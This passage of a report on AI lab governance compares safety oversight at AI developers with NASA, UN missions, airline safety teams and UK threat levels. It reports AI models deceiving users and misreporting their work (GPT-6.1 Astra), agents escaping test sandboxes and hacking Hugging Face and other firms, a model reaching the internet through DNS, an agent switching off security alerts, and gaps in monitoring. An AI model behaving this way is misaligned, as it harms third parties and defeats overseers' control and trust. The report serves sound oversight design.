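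NASA lost Columbia 17 years later. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw the film made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them. The foam had badly damaged the wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia engineers were trying to find out whether there was a problem, so a veto would not have helped them. They needed the power to demand evidence. The accident investigation board criticised NASA for making them prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of making managers prove that it was safe. An evaluator who asks for two more weeks with a model is in much the same position if the company expects her to show in advance what she would find.

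The board called for an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. In the worked example, an analyst who loses nothing from a delay blocks too often. The board's design limits this problem because the authority's main power is over waivers, and managers who meet every requirement don't need one.

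AI developers could copy this fairly easily. The analysts would set the thresholds and the required safeguards, and a product team would need their consent only to release a model that did not meet one of these requirements. The analysts could still make the thresholds much too strict, but they would have to do it openly and before they knew which launch it would affect.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because they were still worried that foam could damage it. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained his reasons publicly. The two men did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, but they left their objections on record, so everyone could see who had objected, who had decided and why. Discovery landed safely, but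 this doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster would also land safely 19 times out of 20.

### A friendly model and a vague warning

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most ChatGPT users had. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or odd beliefs. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

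Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody could measure their concern. OpenAI went with the positive results and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

Betts's argument only partly explains what happened, because the analysis was poor as well as the decision. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and the testers mostly mentioned tone and style without identifying sycophancy as the problem. A tester with a veto might have stopped the update, but she would have had to act on a feeling, and testers presumably have such feelings about many versions that turn out fine.

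A hold would have been more suitable. Two testers who both find a model strange could have the right to one more week to find out what bothers them. In this case, they would have had a good chance of working it out, because ordinary users noticed the flattery almost immediately.

OpenAI made a similar change to its process. It said it would treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly or when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early. But testers still only advise, and somebody else decides whether their unease is serious enough to block a launch.

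### When the analysts want the company to act

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025. An automated system had flagged conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the conversations might point to real violence and wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

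OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police at the time. It said the conversations had not met its standard for a report, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police. It later told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones.

A veto would have been useless to the worried employees, because they wanted the company to act. Besides the power to block a decision, analysts sometimes need the right to start an action, or at least to send the case to someone outside the normal chain who has to decide within a day. Frontier safety frameworks contain a lot about stopping launches and much less about these rights.

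It is harder to say whether OpenAI's decision was unreasonable at the time. Many people write violent fiction or say alarming things to a chatbot without hurting anyone, and a police visit to an innocent teenager can be frightening and even dangerous. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts it had flagged that year. If there were ten, reporting them all would have been a small burden, but the police could hardly have investigated ten thousand. Even so, the people in Tumbler Ridge suffered the consequences of the decision not to report and had no part in the discussion, which is the same defect as in the worked example.

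### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI did what its analysts would have wanted, though possibly not because of their advice. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and its annual developer conference was on 29 September.

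The warning came from internal tests, in which GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The original report did not name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

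Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from lazily giving up at an obstacle. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's retelling of the Wall Street Journal's article, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy and better at finishing demanding tasks without help. So the executives had good numbers in favour of launching, as they did with GPT-4o, but this time the bad signs outweighed them. One difference is that the bad signs were now test results. OpenAI had also promised in 2025 to let deception block a launch, although it has not said whether that promise affected the decision.

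Jain explained the decision publicly, but the published accounts do not state who made it, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended shelving the model, or whether the board's committee was involved. The case therefore shows that a warning can lead OpenAI to shelve a model, but not what level of authority the warning needed.

Shelving the model was also a fairly easy decision for OpenAI. A model that misreports its own work annoys paying customers, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm itself. By late September, the company was under heavy scrutiny because of the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The delay was also shorter than the headlines suggested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A model that customers love but that mainly endangers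 other people would be a better test of OpenAI's restraint.

### The cases that nobody publishes

These cases are a biased sample, because overruled objections are rarely written about unless something goes wrong. Suppose analysts object to fifty launches, executives overrule them every time, and one launch ends in disaster. Investigators will report the ignored warning before that launch, but nobody will write a report on the other 49, so readers will conclude that executives should listen to analysts. The 2006 Discovery launch is valuable because it is a rare published example of an overruled objection after which nothing went wrong.

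Successful objections are also hard to see. If an executive quietly delays a launch by three weeks because an evaluator asked her to, outsiders may never hear of it. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until a newspaper reported it, so it may have dropped other models without outsiders noticing.

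Some employees may not voice warnings because they fear the consequences. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating contacts with an outside researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The three dispute this account and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control.

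Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way other analysts at the company will have noticed, and some may be slower to press an objection. Formal authority is less useful to someone the decision-maker can dismiss. That is one reason the Columbia board wanted separate funding for its technical authority, and one reason it is a weakness that OpenAI's leadership chooses the advisory group's members each year.

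A developer could learn a lot by logging every serious objection, the written answer to it and what happened next, including for launches that went well. After thirty or forty entries, the board would have some idea whether analysts object too often or executives listen too little. The log would be less informative about rare catastrophes, since an objection to a 1% risk will usually look mistaken afterwards even if it was right. Requiring written answers is still the best starting point for most developers. It takes little effort and delays launches by hours at most, and the log would help them decide whether analysts should also have holds or vetoes.

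### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also bind itself in advance. In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. A rule like this can block a decision without anyone needing veto power. An evaluator who shows that a model has crossed the threshold doesn't have to win an argument about the launch, because the company decided what to do before it knew which model would be affected.

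Anthropic removed the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026. It now expects to delay development only under narrower conditions, including a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead.

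The worked example gives this argument some support. Waiting costs $60 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But if a competitor would release an equally dangerous model in the meantime and cause half of that harm anyway, waiting prevents only $50 million of harm. Even an executive who cares about everyone equally should release the model in that case.

But every company can say the same about its competitors, so all of them may go ahead even if delaying together would have done more good than harm. The calculation also depends on how much harm the competitor would cause, and the company making that estimate wants to launch. Anthropic's new policy leaves it free to continue when the race is close, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

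Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the policy's emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Analysts would then have a harder job, because they could no longer show that a model had crossed a threshold and would have to persuade executives each time that a particular small increase in danger should stop the company.

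Developers can sometimes stop despite competition. Bloomberg described OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a heated battle for business customers, yet OpenAI gave up its October launch. It also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. But both interruptions were short, and OpenAI could end them whenever it judged that it had done enough. They are little evidence of whether a developer would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it, as Anthropic's old promise could have required.

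## How do organisations with many members turn shared analysis into action?

Even analysts who can stop a launch need to know when to do it, and the facts are usually scattered among teams that answer to different managers. Peacekeepers, airlines and counter-terrorism agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did, and theirs was harder because the people who held the facts often had different employers. UN missions, the US airline industry and the British government each set up joint units to pool what their members know. The three designs differ most in how people act on the analysis.

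### Two centres in a UN mission

A large UN peacekeeping mission contains soldiers from many countries, police officers, and civilians who work on politics, human rights and elections. The UN calls these groups components. Each has its own chain of command and learns different things. A patrol may notice that a market is empty, while a human rights officer hears from a witness why people are staying away.

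UN missions divide the job of combining this information between two centres. The Joint Operations Centre follows current events and looks ahead several days at most. The Joint Mission Analysis Centre assesses threats and trends further ahead. If a militia blocks a road, the operations centre alerts the mission's leaders and helps the soldiers and police coordinate, while the analysis centre tries to work out whether the militia is preparing to attack the next town.

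The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Joint Operations Centres (JOC)* (2019) sets out the rules for the operations centre. The centre needs at least a chief, a deputy, four to six reporting or operations officers, an administrator and an information manager, and it needs six duty officers to keep watch around the clock. It reports to the head of mission through the chief of staff. Every component must send it a daily report and alerts about urgent events. The centre's staff verify the reports, resolve contradictions and send the leaders a daily summary, plus a "flash" report when something serious happens.

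Soldiers and police officers who join the operations centre take their daily tasks from its chief instead of the component that sent them. The centre can bring components together to plan and recommend that the mission's crisis team meet. It cannot order a patrol, because that authority stays with each component's commanders unless the mission's leaders specifically delegate some of it.

The analysis centre is larger. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Joint Mission Analysis Centres (JMAC)* (2020) sets a minimum of 32 staff for a large mission, 16 to 18 for a medium one and 10 for a small one. The centre's chief is always a civilian, who reports to the chief of staff but also has direct access to the head of mission and attends leadership meetings. The direct access makes it hard for the chief of staff to filter out bad news, and the meetings let the analysts learn what the leaders are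 worried about. Sherman Kent wanted this sort of closeness between analysts and leaders.

The head of mission and the leadership team decide which questions matter most, and the head of mission or the chief of staff assigns the work. Individual components can ask for help with their own decisions, but their requests have lower priority. In return, every component must set up a way to share information promptly with the centre and name a contact.

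The analysis centre also has limits:

- It does not make policy, and it normally recommends a response only if the mission's leaders ask for one.
- It may not investigate the mission's own staff, and has to pass any sign of misconduct to the conduct and discipline team immediately.
- It has to pass alleged human rights violations to the human rights component.
- It has to agree with whoever commissioned a report on who else may read it.

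The limit on recommendations probably makes it easier to share information. A force commander may tell the analysts more if he knows they won't use it to advise the head of mission on where to put his troops. But a leader who reads that an attack is likely has to turn the warning into an order herself, or find someone else to propose one.

AI developers should be more careful about copying the limit on internal investigations. UN analysts mostly study militias and other dangers outside the mission. At an AI developer, the danger often comes from the company's own work, such as a badly configured test environment, so analysts who could only study external dangers would miss much of what matters.

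### What happened in the field

Shared analysis can lead to action. *Intelligence-led Peacekeeping* (Dorn, 2009) describes how the UN mission in Haiti used its analysis centre against the gangs that controlled Cité Soleil, a slum in the capital. Analysts compiled files on gang leaders, which soldiers and police used to plan raids and arrests. It helped that the mission's leaders had already decided to confront the gangs and needed this information.

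The UN mission in Mali already had an analysis centre and an intelligence branch at its military headquarters when it gained an All Sources Information Fusion Unit, staffed mostly by European soldiers, in 2014. As Rietjens and de Waard explained in *UN Peacekeeping Intelligence* (2017), the units' work overlapped, and the new unit kept much of its material on a secure network that most other contingents could not use. The UN later merged the new unit into the military intelligence branch.

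People who withhold information often have decent reasons. European officers have national rules about classified material, and a human rights officer may fear that a witness will be killed if a name leaks. A requirement to share does not remove these duties. Under the 2020 rules, the analysis centre and each component are meant to agree on what will be shared and how confidential it is. That is sensible, though much depends on the people who make each agreement.

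Even good analysis may go unused. *Demystifying Intelligence in UN Peace Operations* (Abilova and Novosseloff, 2016) found that the value of intelligence units depended heavily on whether a mission's leaders understood them and wanted their work. Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz, a retired general, led a UN review of why so many peacekeepers were being killed. In *Improving Security of United Nations Peacekeepers* (2017), he argued that intelligence should lead to action that makes people safer, not just to reports.

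A 2014 evaluation by the UN's internal inspectors found that missions had responded immediately to 101 (20%) of the 507 incidents involving civilians that they reported between 2010 and 2013. One cause of the low response rate was that contingents also answered to their governments at home, which could discourage them from following risky orders.

This figure isn't a fair measure of the joint centres, because some reports must have arrived after the attackers had left, and a mission with two helicopters can't be everywhere. All of this research also predates the 2019 and 2020 rules, and it does not compare similar missions with and without the centres. Still, it suggests that a better analysis unit would not have helped much where commanders were unwilling or unable to move.

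### Airlines and their accidents

In 1996, the crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800 killed 340 people in the United States. The following year the government and the airline industry founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, or CAST, whose members include airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. CAST says its first goal was to cut the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation by 80% by 2007. Members make decisions by consensus and commit to them voluntarily.

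An overview by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team divides the work among three kinds of joint team:

| Team | What it does |
|---|---|
| Joint Safety Analysis Team | Studies accidents to find out what went wrong and what could have prevented them |
| Joint Safety Implementation Team | Turns the findings into "safety enhancements", such as new equipment or training |
| Joint Implementation Measurement Data Analysis Team | Maintains the master plan, measures whether the enhancements work and suggests what to study next |

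One of the worst problems was controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew of a working aircraft fly it into ground or water they haven't noticed. CAST's enhancements included a warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map and alerts the pilots in time to climb. The measurement team could then track how many aircraft had the system and how much risk remained.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has not always kept analysis and implementation apart. One of its later presentations also lists a consolidated team that does both. CAST's history is therefore weak support for strictly separating the people who analyse problems from those who fix them. It does support making a specific person or group responsible for measuring results, although CAST's measurement is not fully separate either, because the team that does it also maintains the plan.

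According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, an average of about 16% a year. The next target was a further 50% cut between 2010 and 2025. The reported result may not measure quite the same thing as CAST's first target, which was for the fatal accident rate. That rate counts crashes, while fatality risk also depends on how many of the people aboard die.

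CAST's contribution to this is harder to measure. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, links the 83% fall directly to the enhancements. The FAA is more cautious and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The terrain warning system illustrates the difficulty, because the FAA also made it compulsory for most airliners in a 2000 rule. If crashes of this type then became rare, the analysts, the regulator and the engineers who invented the system can all claim some credit.

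There is no obvious comparison group either, since CAST worked with the whole US industry at once. Fatal crashes are rare enough that one bad year can change the trend, and people tend to launch safety campaigns after bad years, so some improvement would probably have followed 1996 even if nobody had changed anything.

Researchers could learn more by comparing airlines that adopted an enhancement early with those that adopted it late or refused it. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) makes clear that airlines are free to refuse. But under the proposed order, the FAA would keep confidential the information it receives about who has adopted which enhancement and with what results. This would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the system works, but the FAA argued that companies would stop volunteering safety data without confidentiality.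 It proposed exceptions for matters such as possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct.

CAST is now one of several safety teams connected to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which has one chair from industry and one from government. A company can enter a problem in a shared registry. If the U.S. Aviation Safety Team confirms that the problem affects more than one company or part of the industry, it can assign the problem to the most suitable team, which develops a response and tracks the results. The assigned team serves the same purpose as a named risk owner at an AI company.

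Even in aviation, a hazard can be recorded for years before anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Accident investigators found more than 15,000 incidents involving airliners and helicopters near the airport since 2021, according to Air Freight News, and lawmakers from both parties asked why the FAA had not acted for years. Incidents that happen about ten times a day can easily look normal to the people who record them. In January 2026 the FAA announced a new safety oversight office with one risk management strategy for the whole agency (FAA, 2026).

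### The British terrorism threat level

Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) has brought together experts from the police, government departments and intelligence agencies since June 2003, according to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*. It is based at the headquarters of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, and has representatives from 16 departments and agencies, according to Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*. Its best-known product is the national threat level, a one-word rating that runs from LOW through MODERATE, SUBSTANTIAL and SEVERE to CRITICAL.

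*Threat Levels* (UK Government, 2006) describes a system in which analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) set the threat level and ministers are informed. The analysts weigh the available intelligence, what terrorists can and intend to do, and how soon they might act. If a minister set the level, she might want to raise it to look serious or lower it to calm people before an election, and the public would have reason to suspect her even if she did neither.

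But JTAC does not decide what anyone should do about the threat. Security staff in government and in important industries set a separate response level, which takes account of how vulnerable their own sites are and how much risk they accept. In 2006 there were three:

| Response level | Protective measures | Related threat levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Routine | LOW and MODERATE |
| Heightened | Additional, but sustainable for a long time | SUBSTANTIAL and SEVERE |
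| Exceptional | Maximum | CRITICAL |

This arrangement makes sense because JTAC can judge how likely an attack on the country is, but it can't know which door at a particular stadium has a broken lock. A change in the national threat level therefore does not automatically change the measures at any one site.

On 29 April 2026, a man attacked people with a knife in Golders Green, a part of London with a large Jewish community. The next day JTAC raised the UK's national threat level from SUBSTANTIAL to SEVERE, meaning an attack was highly likely within six months, according to the UK Government's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026). The increase was only partly due to the stabbing, as the threat had been rising for some time. The same day, security minister Dan Jarvis wrote to a parliamentary committee that JTAC had made its assessment independently (*UK National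 Threat Level*, 2026).

Organisations then had to decide what to change. ProtectUK (2026), an official advice service on protection against terrorism, told them to review their security plans and consider additional measures. It gave the response level as Heightened. In the 2006 table, Heightened was also the response level for SUBSTANTIAL. If that still holds, a typical venue stayed in the same category after the rise and would have changed nothing if it simply followed the table, though the announcement may still have made guards more alert.

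The scale has another weakness. ProtectUK's *Purple Guide Chapter on Counter Terrorism* reports that the level has not been below SUBSTANTIAL since before records became public in 2006. Two of the five levels have therefore gone unused, and people who hear the same warning for twenty years may stop noticing it.

Some of those responsible for a site may not use the warning at all. In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as they left a concert at Manchester Arena. Analysts had set the threat level at SEVERE, but the public inquiry found that those in charge of the event did not seem to have taken it into account in their planning. In 2025 Parliament responded by passing a law that will require those responsible for many venues to prepare for attacks. The law left the analysts' role unchanged.

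The analysts can also be wrong. JTAC lowered the threat level in May 2005, and on 7 July four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. In its *Report into the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July 2005* (2006), Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee considered the decision reasonable on the intelligence available and thought the lower level was unlikely to have reduced the chance of preventing the attacks. These findings partly vindicate JTAC, but they also raise the question of how much changing the threat level accomplishes.

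Britain is trying a similar design for AI. In October 2026 MI5's head, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre to separate "the bluster from the realities", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that the centre will combine expertise from several bodies, including the AI Security Institute, to prevent agencies from producing conflicting assessments, and that the government will decide how to respond. The centre is too new for anyone to judge its results.

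### The three designs side by side

| | UN mission | Commercial Aviation Safety Team | UK threat level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies data | Military, police and civilian components, which must report | Airlines, manufacturers and other members, voluntarily | Intelligence agencies, police and departments |
| Who analyses | Operations centre for current events; analysis centre for later threats | Joint analysis team | JTAC |
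| Who decides | Head of mission and leadership team | Members by consensus, then each company for itself | JTAC on the level; security staff on the response |
| Who acts | Components, under their own commanders | Airlines, manufacturers and the regulator | Police, public bodies, companies and venues |
| Who checks | Mission leaders and UN headquarters check that people follow the rules; internal inspectors sometimes study results | Joint measurement team | No routine public check on accuracy; inquiries and a parliamentary committee after some attacks |

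In all three, the analysts come from the member organisations or work with them every day, so a soldier or an airline pilot is less likely to dismiss their analysis as the work of outsiders. The members also keep control of their own people and equipment, which is probably why they tolerate the joint unit. The analysts deliver something regularly, whether a daily summary, a revised plan or a threat level, so readers already know where to look when a crisis begins.

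The designs fail at different points. In Mali, the problems began with sharing information, and at Manchester Arena with using it. Only CAST gives one team ongoing responsibility for checking whether the measures worked. UN headquarters can check whether a mission has an analysis centre with enough staff, but this shows little about whether anyone is safer.

### What an AI developer lacks

UN analysts can compare a threat with a written mandate from the Security Council, and the 2020 rules define a threat as something that may harm that mandate. Components still disagree, but they can argue about the same goal. Airlines compete for passengers, but people frightened by one airline's crash may avoid the others too, so rivals share an interest in preventing crashes. Inside an AI developer, by contrast, researchers want a more capable model and the deployment team wants to release it on time.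 A general promise to build safe AI doesn't settle whether the launch should be delayed by two weeks.

CAST could also draw on decades of accident investigations, in which similar mistakes appeared again and again. AI developers have only a few years of serious incidents, and the next model may fail in a way that no earlier one could. But they can log nearly everything an AI agent does and study near misses in great detail. As the incidents near Reagan airport showed, such records don't help until somebody decides how many near misses require action.

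The fast pace of AI development is the hardest difference to overcome. A SEVERE threat level describes the next six months, but a new AI model can arrive well before they end. CAST measured its first big result over a decade, and at the recent pace about 33 major AI models would come out in that time. JTAC can leave a level in place without an expiry date because it keeps the level under review and terrorists seldom gain new abilities suddenly. AI developers can't rely on such slow change, so they need conditions for reopening an assessment, like those in Anthropic's sabotage report.

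But an AI developer's chief executive can order every team to share its data, accept a decision and carry it out. None of the three organisations has this power. A UN head of mission has to deal with other governments, and CAST cannot compel an airline to do anything. A developer therefore has less excuse than the UN for withheld information or duplicated units.

It could also copy CAST's measurement team fairly cheaply. Before a safeguard goes live, its builders would write down its expected effects, perhaps that a filter will stop 95% of a certain kind of attack and wrongly block one legitimate request in a thousand. A month later, somebody outside that team would compare the forecast with the logs and with the results of new attacks by expert testers. Airlines had to wait years for enough flights and crashes to learn whether a measure worked, but a popular AI service may handle enough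 requests in a few days to show whether the filter blocks too many legitimate ones.

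## How can monitoring, evaluation and deployment teams work together?

An AI developer's evaluation, monitoring and deployment teams work with the same models, but at different speeds and under different incentives. Evaluators may spend weeks on one model, and their managers judge them on whether the report stands up to criticism. Monitoring staff have minutes for each alert, and they look bad if they miss a real problem or repeatedly wake colleagues for false alarms. The deployment team has a launch date and hears from customers whenever a safeguard blocks legitimate work.

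Each team can do its own job well and still leave the others misinformed. Suppose customers complain that a filter blocks ordinary security work, so the deployment team loosens it and the complaints stop. The monitoring team, unaware of the change, sees more alerts and concludes that the model has started to misbehave. The evaluators aren't told either, so their report still describes the old filter.

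A low number of alerts can be misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that safeguards which block an action also limit what staff can learn about how the model would behave without them. Monitoring staff who see few alerts therefore need to know what the deployment team's filters stopped, and what the model did when evaluators tested it without those filters.

Test results are a poor forecast of how often monitoring staff will see a model misbehave. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. So evaluators can probably tell the deployment team which of two models is safer, but they need the monitoring team's data to estimate how often either will misbehave.

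### Which step was slow in July?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports on the incident. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's coverage of the reports. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune, and the timing of the escape from OpenAI's later replay.

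| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| More than 30 hours before the break-in | Agents leave their isolated test environment |
| 11–13 July (Saturday to Monday) | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

Detection was the slowest step because OpenAI's monitors did not cover the model involved. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the public learned of the attack from the victim, and someone had reported it to the authorities before either company understood what was happening.

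It is harder to say whether OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work. Four days is not long for tracing a computer attack, and many others might want to break into Hugging Face. But somebody at OpenAI presumably knew that a large hacking test had been running that weekend. If one person had been responsible for comparing a list of running tests with public reports of attacks, OpenAI might have made the connection on 16 July. Once it did, it quickly paused the riskiest work.

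OpenAI had already withdrawn another model from internal use after it repeatedly tried to get around restrictions, and was building new safeguards for that model. (The two may have been versions of the same model, although thezvi notes that they may have been distinct.) In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who called the withdrawn system "well loved", so withdrawing it meant giving up something staff valued. In a later post, *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi claims that the July test ran without meaningful supervision despite repeated warnings. OpenAI admitted only that monitors were missing and that it had underestimated the model. Even so, having just seen a model try to get around restrictions in internal use, OpenAI had good reason to check who was monitoring its evaluations.

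In September, the slow step was stopping the run. On Sunday the 20th, the monitors quickly caught the model that had used a DNS service to reach the internet, and a person soon acknowledged the alert. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to CIOL, an Indian technology site. OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped the run automatically.

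| Step | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| First alert from OpenAI's monitors | None during the attack | About 12 minutes |
| A person looks at it | No alert to look at | About 3 minutes later |
| Activity stops | Containment began on 20 July, a week after the attack ended | About 2.5 hours after the alert |
| Wider pause | Frontier runs with code execution or internet tools, then other work | 11 days for the most capable models |

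If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms covered the September alert, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier. OpenAI had greatly improved detection by then, but people still did not know who or what was supposed to stop the run. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

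### One record that all three teams use

A shared risk register is the easiest way to make gaps like the one in July visible. Campos and colleagues recommend keeping a risk register, and it becomes more useful if all three teams must fill in their part. The entry below continues the invented example of the evaluator whose model solved 26 of 40 hacking tasks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A model in training or testing reaches the live internet |
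| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |
| From the evaluation team | Model solves 26 of 40 hacking tasks; the team expected 10 |
| From the monitoring team | Covers training runs; does not cover weekend hacking tests |
| From the deployment team | Several hundred employees use the model |
| Trigger | Any confirmed outside connection stops the job at once |
| Reopen the assessment if | A job escapes, a safeguard changes or a new version solves 5 more tasks |

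The most important words in this entry are "does not cover weekend hacking tests". The owner now has to arrange monitoring, stop the tests or accept the gap under her own name. A team maintaining the register alone would probably omit this line, since evaluators may not know what the monitors cover and monitoring staff may not know about the tests.

Thresholds work better when a finding by one team changes what another team does. Constantin reported that the August finding about Astra's hacking skill made monitoring mandatory for all of Astra's work with tools. Monitoring can also inform training decisions. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how many warnings about misbehaviour its monitors raise, and uses the trend in deciding whether to continue, change or pause the run. It has given no warning rate that would force a pause, so the decision remains a matter of judgement.

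OpenAI has described an incident that all three teams could act on. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and switched off security alerts. The monitoring team could look for other agents that had done the same. But if only that team acted, the next model might make the same mistake, so the evaluators could turn the case into a test for every later model, and the deployment team could remove agents' permission to change alert settings.

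The two weekend incidents suggest that someone also has to be on duty when an alert arrives. A duty officer is a named person on shift who receives urgent alerts, knows whom to call and has the authority to act. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended an alert system that contacts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run before it leads to harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommended recording agents' actions in logs that nobody can later alter, so that investigators from different teams work from the same evidence.

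The last instrument is a rule that reopens earlier assessments after an incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows staff to reassess a model when new data appear, according to The Decoder. A stronger rule would require the reassessment and suspend the earlier approval until it is finished. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found 141,006 cases in which a test environment had open internet access, according to thezvi. In three of them, its models had broken into real companies without anyone at Anthropic noticing. Anthropic did this review because of a competitor's incident, so a company should certainly do as much after its own.

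### OpenAI's stage reviews and safety cases

OpenAI requires safety reviews before internal use and before public release. In these reviews, it assesses whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. During research, teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out of the training environment so that staff can find weak points before a model in training does.

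OpenAI also tests how monitorable a model is, meaning how reliably monitors can spot misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that plans to cheat is easier to catch if it writes the plan down. This test helps the three teams work together because evaluators learn whether the monitoring team's main tool works on a new model before the deployment team relies on it.

Reviewers see a model only at certain moments. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several existing practices have not kept up. A model can become much more capable midway through training, long before anyone proposes to move it to the next stage.

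OpenAI fills part of this gap by requiring every research workload in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). In the safety case for a new hacking test, the evaluators could state what the model can do, the monitoring team could confirm that its monitor covers the job, and the people who run the computers could list the systems the model can reach. If OpenAI had required a safety case in July, its author would have had to disclose that no monitor was running, which might have led the approver to ask why.

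The requirement's effect depends on what counts as a safety case. Six weeks before announcing the requirement, OpenAI described full safety cases as a distant goal, so the documents attached to jobs are probably much less extensive than the safety case for an aircraft. OpenAI's guidelines for their content are written for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear what a safety case should contain for an evaluation like the one in July. The press accounts also do not identify who approves the safety cases.

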